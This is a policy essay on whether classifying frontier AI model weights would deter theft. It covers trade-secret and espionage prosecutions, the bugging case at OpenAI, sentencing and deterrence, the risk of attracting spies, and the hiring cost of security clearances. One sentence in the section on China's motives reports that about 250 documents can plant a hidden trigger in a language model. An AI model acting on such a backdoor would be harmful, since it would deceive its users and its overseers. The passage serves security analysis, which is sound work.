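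Both sides have appealed. Ding is challenging his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department wants the economic espionage verdicts restored, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department would have to persuade the appeals court that a reasonable jury could have convicted him of economic espionage on the evidence it heard.

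On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates. Sanctions do not require proof before a jury, so the department could act against companies that a San Francisco court would struggle to reach. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, and no trial has tested the government's evidence against the investor.

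Other prosecutors have proved a foreign link. Walter Liew's company had contracts to supply Chinese state-owned firms with DuPont's method of making a white pigment. In 2014, those contracts helped prosecutors win the first jury conviction for economic espionage, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage*. But the Justice Department could not finish its case against the buyer, the state-owned Pangang Group, and permanently dropped the charges in July 2026, after 15 years, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

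Classification would have made Ding easier to prosecute. If his files had been classified defence secrets, prosecutors could have used section 793, which punishes people who wilfully keep such files without permission, even if no other country benefits. But Google would have had to clear or exclude more than 160,000 people, a larger group than the Manhattan Project employed at its peak. Congress could get much of the same legal benefit by raising the penalty for ordinary theft of the most valuable AI secrets.

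### Sentences with and without classification

| Person | What they took or disclosed | Main charge | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Designs for Google's AI computers | Theft of trade secrets | 1 year less a day |
| Anthony Levandowski | Google's self-driving car files | Theft of trade secrets | 18 months |
| Xiaoqing Zheng | General Electric's turbine technology | Conspiracy to commit economic espionage | 2 years |
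| Chenguang Gong | Missile-detection technology | Theft of trade secrets | 3 years 10 months |
| Reality Winner | One classified NSA report | Espionage Act, section 793 | 5 years 3 months |
| Jack Teixeira | Classified military intelligence | Espionage Act, section 793 | 15 years |
| Joshua Schulte | CIA hacking tools | Espionage Act, hacking and other crimes | 40 years |

Winner, an NSA contractor, received a sentence more than five times as long as Ding's for giving a news website a single report on Russian election hacking. Levandowski served none of his sentence because President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. These cases suggest that judges punish disclosing classified information much more severely than stealing trade secrets.

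The seven cases differ in other ways, though. Part of Schulte's sentence was for possessing child abuse images. Teixeira exposed intelligence about a war in progress, while prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed his files to anybody, according to The Wire China. Gong's case is closer to a theft of classified information because, according to the Justice Department, he took technology developed for the US government to detect missile launches. He received nearly four years under the same law as Ding, so some of the gap in sentences probably reflects the military importance of the secrets.

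Americans who spied for foreign governments have received the longest prison terms. Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen and John Walker all got life, and Ana Montes got 25 years. But courts can also give long sentences for stealing company secrets. In 2022 a judge sentenced Xu Yanjun to 20 years for economic espionage and related crimes. Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, had tried to steal aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation.

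Under federal sentencing guidelines, the recommended term for stealing a trade secret depends heavily on the financial loss. A laboratory still has its weights after a thief copies them, so the thief's lawyers could argue, as Ding's did, that it lost nothing. But the guidelines also let judges consider what the stolen information cost to develop. If a judge used the $78 million estimate for training GPT-4, the recommended sentence would probably approach the ten-year maximum for a single count of theft. Ding's sentence may therefore be a poor guide to what someone who stole frontier weights would receive.

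### Whether longer sentences deter theft

In a 2013 review of research on deterrence, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that people respond more to the likelihood that the police will catch them than to the severity of the punishment. He found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences prevents much crime. Whether a researcher thinks he has a 5 per cent chance of a 40-year sentence or a 40 per cent chance of a five-year one, he faces two years in prison on average, but Nagin's conclusion suggests that the second threat would deter more people.

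Most of this research concerns ordinary crimes such as burglary. An engineer planning to steal weights may calculate more carefully than a burglar, so a longer sentence could deter him more. It would probably matter less to someone like Theodore Hall, who spied because of his beliefs. Teixeira began posting secrets less than four years after Winner was sentenced, but his case doesn't show how many other people her punishment deterred.

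If the likelihood of getting caught matters most for deterrence, spending on logs and alarms may deter more insiders than a classification order. Companies can install these themselves, and the FBI already investigates the theft of trade secrets, as it did in Ding's case. Classification could still make detection and prosecution somewhat more likely, because contractors must report the loss of classified information, while a company without that duty may prefer to keep a theft quiet. But Congress could require AI laboratories to report thefts even if their weights aren't classified.

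Longer prison sentences do little to deter hackers who stay in a country that won't extradite them. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none is known to have stood trial. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a hacker in Shanghai whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The State Department was also offering up to $10 million for information about state-directed hackers, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Treasury Sanctions Company, Hacker Associated with Salt Typhoon*.

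Xu was an exception because he travelled to Belgium, which arrested him in 2018 and extradited him. Classification might have made his extradition harder. Many extradition treaties exclude political offences, and courts often count traditional espionage as one but are more likely to treat the theft of trade secrets as an ordinary crime.

Criminal charges may have some effect as diplomatic pressure. In 2015, after the charges against the five officers and threats of sanctions, President Xi Jinping agreed with President Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies. The security company FireEye observed fewer Chinese intrusions into American networks around that time, but the decline had begun in 2014 and may also have reflected changes within the Chinese military.

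Prosecutors sometimes avoid a trial because it could reveal the secret they want to protect. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge replace classified evidence with a summary. If a summary would be unfair to the defendant, the government may have to disclose the evidence or drop charges.

In 1999 prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, with 59 counts for copying computer codes used to simulate nuclear weapons. Many of the counts carried a possible life sentence. Lee spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. Then the judge ruled that some of the secret material was relevant to his defence, and an FBI agent admitted giving misleading testimony. Prosecutors accepted a guilty plea to one count, and the judge sentenced Lee to time served and apologised to him.

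Companies face a similar risk in trade-secret cases. A judge can restrict who sees the evidence, but the defence still needs to know what the defendant supposedly took. Prosecutors have argued that they need not identify the secret if they charge only an attempt or a conspiracy. The law firm Orrick's 2019 commentary, *In a Blockbuster Economic Espionage Act Prosecution, an Attempt by the Government*, objects that a defendant then can't show that he never meant to steal a trade secret.

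Prosecuting a theft of weights could reveal less than prosecuting a theft of designs. An expert can show that the suspect's file is identical to the laboratory's by comparing short digital fingerprints of the two files, which don't reveal their contents. Prosecutors might still have to reveal how the laboratory stored the weights and which alarms detected the thief, which could help other thieves.

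## Whether a declared national asset draws more spies

Classifying model weights would expose thieves to longer prison sentences, but it might also attract more thieves, because other governments could learn which files Washington most wants to protect. The fullest argument about this effect concerns a bigger step, a government merger of the leading laboratories into a single project.

### Harder to rob, but more worth robbing

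Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson make the argument in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. They offer the note as rough, and they accept that a merged project would be harder to steal from because it would have fewer separate security systems that could fail, more money to spend on security than any one company, and access to the government's best protection.

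Foreign intelligence services might attack a single national project harder and earlier, which would leave it less time to finish its defences. If the project employed more people and used more buildings than the separate laboratories had together, spies would have more ways in. The government could provide or demand strong security at several companies without merging them. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that nobody can yet say whether a single project would make theft less likely.

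They expect better defences to shut out many criminals and weaker states. But China has the skill to keep trying, and the race with the United States would give it the strongest motive. A single project might therefore do more to stop weights from spreading widely than to keep them from China, the thief that Leopold Aschenbrenner and other advocates of state secrecy fear most.

One reader of the note objected that it compares a powerful project with less powerful companies on the same date. The reader argued that equally capable models would be equally worth stealing, whoever owned them, and that a government project would guard its model better than a company would. On this view, the merged project would simply reach a given level of ability sooner, because it would have more computers.

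Hadshar and Davidson replied that if Washington merged all its computing power into one project, Chinese leaders would have more reason to believe that AGI mattered above everything else and that the United States meant to dominate. They might then try much harder to steal the weights than if a private company had built the same model. The reader found this plausible, but added that Chinese leaders might interpret a project founded to make AI safe differently. Hadshar and Davidson thought a project founded to beat China was much more likely.

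Their reply depends on China not already believing these things. American officials have since said a good deal in public. In October 2026 Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, called winning the "global super intelligence race" a "national security prerogative", in a statement quoted by Information Age, an Australian technology news site. After such statements, China would probably learn less from a decision to classify one company's weights than it would have learned from a merger in 2024. The decision could still help a foreign intelligence service choose a target by showing which of dozens of models worried American officials most. Officials could try to keep the order secret, but customers and researchers would notice if a model disappeared, as Georgii Flerov noticed the missing papers on fission.

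### How many more attacks would cancel better defences

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory faces 10 attempted thefts a year, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of success. It avoids a theft only if all 10 fail, so the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If state protection cuts the chance per attempt to 2 per cent, the yearly risk falls to about 18 per cent. If attempts then rose to about 25 a year, the risk would return to about 40 per cent.

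| Attempts in a year | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% |
| 25 | 2% | 40% |
| 10 ordinary and 1 top-priority | 2% and 27% | 40% |
| 25 | 5% | 72% |

When the chances are this small, a defence that makes each attempt 2.5 times less likely to succeed no longer reduces the overall risk of theft once there are about 2.5 times as many attempts. A single top-priority operation with a 27 per cent chance of success would cancel the improvement just as 15 extra ordinary attempts would. Such operations are scarce, so the effect of a declaration depends largely on whether it would persuade a leading cyber power to use one against the weights.

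Merging several companies' work into a single project could lower the overall risk of theft. If three companies each faced 10 attempts, and each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of losing at least one model would be 79 per cent. If foreign services instead aimed all 30 attempts at a single project, and each had a 2 per cent chance of success, the risk would be 45 per cent. The country would be better off even though the project attracted three times as many attacks as any one company had, provided the three companies' models had been about equally worth stealing. Classifying only one company's weights would not have this benefit, because the other two companies would remain exposed.

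Real attempts aren't independent, because a flaw that lets one intruder in may let in the next, and an intelligence service that fails once learns something for its second try. The calculations are therefore useful mainly for comparing an increase in attacks with an improvement in defence.

### What China has reason to steal

Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that until recently China had limited reasons to steal American AI. Lohn leads a team at Georgetown University that studies AI and cybersecurity. He thinks the motives are growing because the best models have begun to give a tactical advantage, especially in finding software flaws. His example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that the public couldn't try. Lohn said China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do. AI companies also hold lists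 of thousands of newly discovered flaws in other people's software, which a spy could use without taking a model.

The Mythos example gives the targeting argument a firmer basis than signals about American intentions. If a government withdraws a model from sale, rivals can examine it only by stealing it. At present they can use distillation, which is easier. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. If classification closed that route, some of the effort might shift to stealing the weights. But a company creates the same temptation when it keeps a model to itself, as Anthropic had already done with Mythos without any classification order.

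Lohn also warned Americans against assuming that China shares their fixation on having the best model. In his account, Chinese companies compete for users by giving away models that are good enough for many purposes. The Chinese government blocks American AI services, and the US commerce secretary had just told the Senate that China had bought none of the AI chips newly available to it. Chinese officials may fear that the United States could cut off China's access to foreign technology in a crisis, or that the makers of that technology have tampered with it. American studies have found that 250 documents are enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model.

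A thief may not find such a trigger even if the stolen weights work, so officials as suspicious as Lavrentiy Beria might still hesitate to use them. Weights taken from a site guarded by American intelligence might arouse more suspicion than weights taken from a company, which would make them slightly less attractive to steal.

Lohn called China's incentives "mixed" but had no doubt that China was acquiring the technology. Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips, and the government had tempted or coerced researchers to move to China. He estimated that Chinese models were about six months behind the American leaders. Stealing a model to close that gap would be useful, but it might not justify an intelligence service's best operation unless the model could do something that the next Chinese model could not.

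### The recorder behind the television

In late September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. The Justice Department says the device was installed about two days before it was found, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. OpenAI said that its own models helped staff understand the device and identify the employee who had planted it, and that it then went to the FBI. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer and permanent US resident. Information Age reports that agents found a second, identical device in a bag he had left at the office.

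Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. Prosecutors said a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI venture, and the Saudi consulate offered to pay his whole bail. His lawyers answered that he had travelled between the United States and Saudi Arabia 20 times in five years, was about to start parental leave and expected to become an American citizen soon, but a judge kept him in jail.

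By late November investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI. The recordings totaled more than 160 hours and included at least one meeting with a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the Financial Times. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) describes a court filing in which prosecutors say he sorted the files by date, renamed them by subject, uploaded some to Dropbox, and photographed a confidential document about a partnership. They also say he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government while he was recording.

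Alfozan has not been charged with working for a foreign state. The indictment of 27 October accuses him only of intercepting conversations, as Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) points out. The maximum sentence for that is five years. Investigators were considering adding an economic espionage charge that month, EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026) reported. In November prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, though one prosecutor later said that Alfozan's computer held trade-secret material.

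Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors asked the court to reverse the decision and were due to argue their request on 3 December. The court has set his trial for 20 January.

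OpenAI found the device quickly, identified a suspect and called the police, as a serious private company should be able to do. But two days may understate how long detection took, because prosecutors say the recordings date from throughout September. If they are right, OpenAI missed weeks of eavesdropping before it found anything. The company had no power to search Alfozan's home computer, and without the FBI it might never have learned how much he had recorded. A microphone in a meeting room is a good way to steal plans and algorithmic insights, but it can't copy a weight file, and OpenAI says it has no sign that Alfozan improperly accessed or took model weights.

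Officials spoke about the case more boldly than prosecutors did in court. FBI director Kash Patel said the device was meant to capture discussions of OpenAI's superintelligence technology. Scott Schelble, who heads the FBI's San Francisco office, said the bureau was determined to protect sensitive research and proprietary technology, according to Dagens PS (2026), a Swedish business newspaper. That general promise doesn't show how many agents work on AI companies.

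### Nvidia and Palantir

Two other American technology companies were in the news over spying in November 2026. One was Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces. Prosecutors announced the indictment of Igor D'iu, a Russian accused of acting for his government, but did not name the company he had watched. A person familiar with the investigation told Reuters that it was Palantir, according to the Reuters report *US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent* in The Straits Times.

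According to the charges, D'iu's handlers recruited him on the messaging service Telegram and told him to photograph employees' laptop screens in a coffee shop near the company's office. They also told him to leave his own computer nearby so they could use it remotely to collect information. CBS News' *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm* reports that in September he followed a woman from the company for nearly 30 miles, along back roads and through a red light, until she called the police. The FBI later found a notebook with the addresses of ten employees. The handlers reportedly said the work was for "the Motherland" (L.A. Times, *Russian spy stalked, photographed Silicon Valley tech defense company workers, feds say*, 2026). A person familiar with Palantir's thinking said the operation failed.

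Prosecutors say Russia targeted Palantir because Ukraine was using its technology in the war. If they are right, this case is the best evidence here that a company attracts spies by becoming important to a government's military. But Palantir became important through its customers and its public support for Ukraine. An AI laboratory could attract the same attention by selling to the Pentagon, whether or not the government classified its weights.

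In the Nvidia case, American intelligence agencies reportedly concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, had gathered information for China and grown close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. NDTV Profit's *Love, Sex Aur Dhokha* reports that the alleged aims were to learn Nvidia's plans and perhaps to influence its position on selling chips to China, but that nobody has independently established the claims in public. China denies them. Qazinform's *Nvidia, CEO Huang sued over alleged ties to suspected Chinese spy* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board opened an inquiry on 8 November and said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised the company's confidential information. Huang admitted to an affair and resigned four days later.

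*Druck für die NVIDIA-Aktie?*, a German article, relays the New York Times' report that officials briefed President Trump about a year earlier, that he took no action because he didn't want to disturb chip sales and trade with China, and that Huang had received no formal warning. If this is accurate, the government had knowledge that a company can't obtain for itself and didn't share it. Classified status might have obliged officials to act, but they could have warned Huang without it.

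### Claims that spies are already inside

Constantin reports that Anthropic, in a filing before its stock market listing in November, said it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them. The company also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff. Companies list even remote risks in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic said the false applications had already happened. The applicants were not necessarily after weights. North Korean workers, for example, have taken remote jobs at many American companies under false names, largely to earn money for their government.

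Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September, told a podcast he was "90% sure" that China already had spies at both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He offered no evidence, as World Journal's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* notes in its summary of a South China Morning Post report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. According to the same report, 38 per cent of top AI researchers in the United States come from China, but that is not evidence that any of them spies.

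Coxon spent three years inside the laboratories, so he may have seen something he can't discuss. He also wants AI development to slow down, and he used the claim to argue that an American lead is worth little because China can steal the results at any time. Someone could reach a figure like his without inside knowledge, because even if only a tiny share of people are spies, a workforce of thousands very likely includes at least one. Even if Coxon is right, a spy in the finance department or on an ordinary research team may be unable to copy the weights. A laboratory needs to know whether any of the few people with access to the weights is a spy, which can't be determined from his estimate.

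### Whether the attacks have already increased

Some of the suspected spying began before the government's memorandum of June 2026. Photographers saw the Megaspeed executive with Huang from June 2024, and Linwei Ding copied Google's files in 2022 and 2023. Constantin reports that the head of Strider, which sells intelligence about state-backed theft, says foreign services target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries, though he profits from that belief. The larger number of reported cases in late 2026 may partly reflect that laboratories have hired investigators and that each case drew attention to the next.

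The effect of a declaration depends heavily on how often spies already target a laboratory. If it already faces 25 attempts a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, its yearly risk of theft is 72 per cent. Cutting the chance per attempt to 2 per cent lowers that risk to 40 per cent, and a declaration would bring few new attackers to offset the reduction.

But the known operations were mostly crude. Finding a man on Telegram and wrapping a recorder in toilet paper are far less sophisticated than what RAND expects of a great power's top-priority operation. If foreign services have so far kept their best people for other targets, a declaration could still draw them to the laboratories. If those people are already there undetected, a declaration would change much less, and stronger protection would be urgent. The public cases don't show which is true.

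A publicly announced partnership with the NSA could also attract spies, even if the laboratory's weights stayed unclassified. The government can reduce the risk by saying less about which laboratories it protects. For example, the NSA's deputy director declined to name the companies in the agency's testing programme, so foreign services had to work out which laboratories it was helping.

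## What clearance rules would cost in hiring

Classification could attract spies to a laboratory, and it could also drive researchers away, because the US government normally gives clearances only to American citizens. Many of the researchers who build frontier models in the United States come from other countries. If a laboratory lost enough of them, its security could suffer too.

### Foreign researchers in American laboratories

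AI companies don't publish their researchers' nationalities, so the closest figures cover where researchers come from or studied. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that, as of July 2023, roughly 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel cite the figure in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 article on the national security law website Just Security. The figure overstates how many people a citizenship rule would exclude, because it includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied abroad.

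*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes a sample of 675 researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted in 2019. Of those working at US institutions, 31 per cent had earned their first degree in the United States, 27 per cent in China, and 11 per cent each in India and Europe. By 2022, researchers of Chinese origin made up nearly half of the authors sampled worldwide, up from 29 per cent. Khawam and Schnabel put the share at 38 per cent in 2024, crediting the same research project, so the recent trend is uncertain.

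Immigrants can hold a clearance once they become citizens, though investigators may look hard at their relatives abroad. Green card holders cannot, but agencies can give a non-citizen with rare expertise limited access to material classified up to Secret. Most immigrants must hold a green card for five years before they can apply for citizenship, so a laboratory could not wait for its foreign staff to become eligible.

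### Eight months for a Top Secret clearance

Citizens would have to wait as well. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, gives an average of 148 days for the tier that includes Top Secret clearances and 85 days for the tier that includes Secret, against goals of 75 and 40 days. These averages cover January to March 2026 and exclude the slowest tenth of cases. The Top Secret tier had averaged 220 days two quarters earlier, so the process is getting faster. But according to Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*, the council had published the same averages of 148 and 85 days as projections a quarter before, so they may still change.

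Laboratory staff would probably apply as contractor employees, who wait longer than the government-wide average. That average includes a very large number of military recruits, according to ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026). For contractor employees alone, with the slowest cases included, ClearanceJobs reports 243 days for Top Secret and 197 for Secret. The 243 days consist of 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. Applicants for jobs in the intelligence agencies wait nine to twelve months on average, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*.

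None of these numbers is very reliable. GAO, Congress's auditor, has reported that the data are not good enough for officials to oversee the system. Jones adds that 36 of the 42 statistics the auditors sampled from 2024 were inaccurate, a third of them by 20 per cent or more. Agencies say they have since corrected the method.

About 80 per cent of people being vetted can start work before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of the agencies had supplied data. To do so, company staff need a temporary clearance, which non-citizens can't get, and nobody publishes how long it takes to get one. Officials can withdraw the clearance, with no right of appeal, and it doesn't automatically cover compartmented information, the category frontier weights might well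 belong in.

Officials could shorten the wait for laboratory staff by handling their cases first. The agency that runs most investigations had at least 120,000 cases pending in mid-2026, so a few thousand more would add only a few per cent. The agency also claims that AI is speeding up background checks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*), although the published averages still run to months. The citizenship rule would be a more lasting obstacle, because faster processing wouldn't help non-citizens, who can't apply.

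### From 100 cleared jobs to 2,000

The cost depends mostly on how many people need access to the weights. Sella Nevo told AI Frontiers that RAND's top security level does not require the whole organisation to work in a SCIF, and that such a requirement is "very, very far" from what anyone is suggesting. He accepted that the small groups working under such rules would mostly dislike them.

Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 staff, and non-citizens make up 40 per cent of the staff in every kind of job. It replaces 15 per cent of its staff each year, and each newcomer to a job that requires a clearance waits 243 days for one. The 40 and 15 per cent are guesses.

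| Share of jobs needing a clearance | Cleared jobs | Non-citizens who must give up those jobs | Other jobs in the laboratory | New hires waiting at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 40 | 1,900 | 10 |
| 25% | 500 | 200 | 1,500 | 50 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 800 | None | 200 |

If only 5 per cent of jobs need a clearance, the laboratory can move the 40 non-citizens in those jobs to other work and replace them with citizens it already employs. This could still hurt the laboratory if the 40 include the people who best understand how the training system works. At 25 per cent, the laboratory still has enough citizens to fill the jobs, but they may not have the right skills. If every job needs a clearance, 800 people have to leave.

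If only people with direct access to the weights needed clearances, and everyone else used a controlled interface, a laboratory would probably have to clear 5 per cent of its staff or fewer. Jason Arnold would also classify the methods for building high-risk models. Most researchers use those methods every day, so a large part of the technical staff would need clearances. Nevo's reassurance therefore applies to a rule about weights, but much less to one that also classifies algorithmic insights.

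### How losing staff can weaken security

Security engineers and the people who maintain the servers would also need clearances. They are already in short supply, and a laboratory that may hire only citizens has fewer candidates to choose from. Outside help would be hard to get in an emergency. Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) concludes that existing hiring and clearance procedures can't bring AI experts into government as quickly as a national security crisis would require. One of the three most promising schemes for bringing them in excludes employees of for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is. Staff at a government site who discovered a flaw in its defences might therefore be unable to show it to the person best able to fix it. An export order briefly had a similar effect in June 2026, when it kept many of Anthropic's foreign employees away from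 the company's newest models, as Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*.

People who leave may join a competitor. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a start-up instead. He was talking about isolating staff, which a laboratory can do without clearances and which classifying weights does not require. But researchers have also left for lesser reasons. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, moved from Anthropic to Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat, according to The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

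A departing researcher can't lawfully take the weights, but he will remember how to train a model. California, where most of the leading laboratories are based, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. A clearance rule that made the weights safer could therefore spread the algorithmic insights behind them if it led researchers to leave. The country keeps a researcher's knowledge if he joins another American company, but not if he goes abroad.

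Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who came from China and worked at US institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to China and three had gone elsewhere. The ten included two company founders and two leaders of AI work at large technology firms. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. No clearance rule forced the ten to leave, so their departures are better seen as the normal rate. A rule that removed hundreds of people at once would probably raise that rate.

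### Qian Xuesen and the China Initiative

The most famous loss of this kind is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He held an American clearance during the Second World War despite his Chinese citizenship, and in 1945 the US military sent him to Germany to question captured rocket engineers. In 1950 officials withdrew his clearance because the FBI believed he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. He denied it, and the government never publicly proved that he had spied.

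Qian then tried to leave for China. The authorities detained him for about two weeks and kept him in the country for another five years, so that what he knew would go out of date. They let him leave in 1955, after talks with China about American prisoners. He became a leader of China's missile programme, which launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who knew him, called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

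China might have built missiles without Qian, since the Soviet Union gave it rockets and advisers in the late 1950s. His secrets were old by the time he arrived, and his ability to organise a programme and train engineers was probably more useful. A skilled AI researcher would take similar abilities with him, and no American official could plausibly hold him for five years first. But Qian left after an accusation and five years of confinement, and a researcher who had only been moved to a different team under a new rule would have much less reason to go.

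More recent evidence comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. Prosecutors also pursued university scientists under it, often accusing them of hiding Chinese funding rather than of spying. Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped nearly all the charges against ethnic Chinese scientists. Sheehan and Zhuang say only that many of the cases collapsed. They also cite a 2021 survey in which 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

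For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. They found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Frightened or angry scientists may have been more likely to answer, and thinking about leaving is very different from doing it, as the 87 who stayed suggest.

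The larger loss may be researchers who never come to the United States. Between 2019 and 2022 the share of the conference's researchers who worked at US institutions fell from 59 to 42 per cent, while China's share rose from 11 to 28 per cent. The pandemic and the growth of Chinese universities and companies explain some of this, and how much was due to American suspicion is unknown. The China Initiative had little to do with clearances, but it is evidence of how scientists react when a government treats their origins as a threat. A badly explained clearance rule might make them feel they are being treated the same way.

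### Vetting people by what they can reach

Khawam and Schnabel would scale vetting to the harm a person's access could cause, regardless of nationality. Most employees would face little more than a check of their immigration status and a search of government watchlists. Those who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would face a review of "substantive contacts", such as regular travel to certain countries or business ties there. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire, and the laboratory would keep checking them afterwards. The laboratory would also log staff queries to its internal models and the models' outputs.

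The model for this is the technology control plan, which sets out who may see which technology. Defence contractors and chip makers have used these plans for decades. They need them because US law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export.

One obstacle is that California law lets candidates request a copy of the report when an employer hires an outside firm to investigate them. A foreign intelligence service could use that report to learn what had aroused suspicion. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive findings and give the laboratory only a recommendation. That would require officials with time to investigate. Military Times reports that a watchdog found the Pentagon had two people to check 27,000 research awards for ties to adversaries.

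Chinese researchers would also gain less from the plan than others. If their work involved controlled technology, the laboratory would need a separate licence for each of them and would have to keep them off that work while it waited. The government's policy is to refuse licences for weapons-related technical data. The review of contacts is supposed to replace nationality as a test, but it covers continuing contact with people from certain countries. Almost anyone who grew up in China phones relatives there, so reviewers who applied the rule mechanically would still end up sorting people by origin.

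Role-based vetting, like other vetting, would have trouble finding spies when most staff are loyal. But it would let a laboratory keep a foreign expert in a sensitive job when it has good reason to trust him, which a clearance rule would rarely allow.

### Scientists who accepted the rules

Advocates of clearances can reply that first-rate scientists have worked under such rules for 80 years. The Manhattan Project attracted many of the best physicists of its time, and the nuclear weapons laboratories still recruit good ones. Ball's objection would be weaker if Congress applied the same rule to every American developer of frontier models, because engineers couldn't avoid it by changing employers. AI companies can also pay far more than a government laboratory to make up for the inconvenience.

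The best-known recent cases in AI support a citizenship rule to some extent. One involves Linwei Ding, who is Chinese and was convicted by a jury of stealing Google's trade secrets. The other involves Abdulrahman Alfozan, who is Saudi and denies spying on OpenAI. Both would normally have been ineligible for a clearance, but neither is known to have taken model weights, so a rule about access to the weights might have left them in their jobs.

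The Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for the present rules, because it employed foreigners. Enrico Fermi led the construction of the world's first nuclear reactor in 1942, while he was still an Italian citizen and the United States was at war with Italy. A strict citizenship rule would have kept him out. It would also have excluded the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs, but not Theodore Hall, David Greenglass or George Koval, who were American citizens and also spied for the Soviet Union.

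Today's government laboratories also rely on foreigners for part of their work. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee held a hearing on the risks posed by foreign nationals from "countries of risk" at the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. These laboratories can employ foreign scientists on unclassified research while keeping weapons work for cleared citizens. An AI laboratory could divide its staff the same way if the government classified only the weights, but that would be much harder if the government classified the training methods too.

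## How overclassification weakens secrecy

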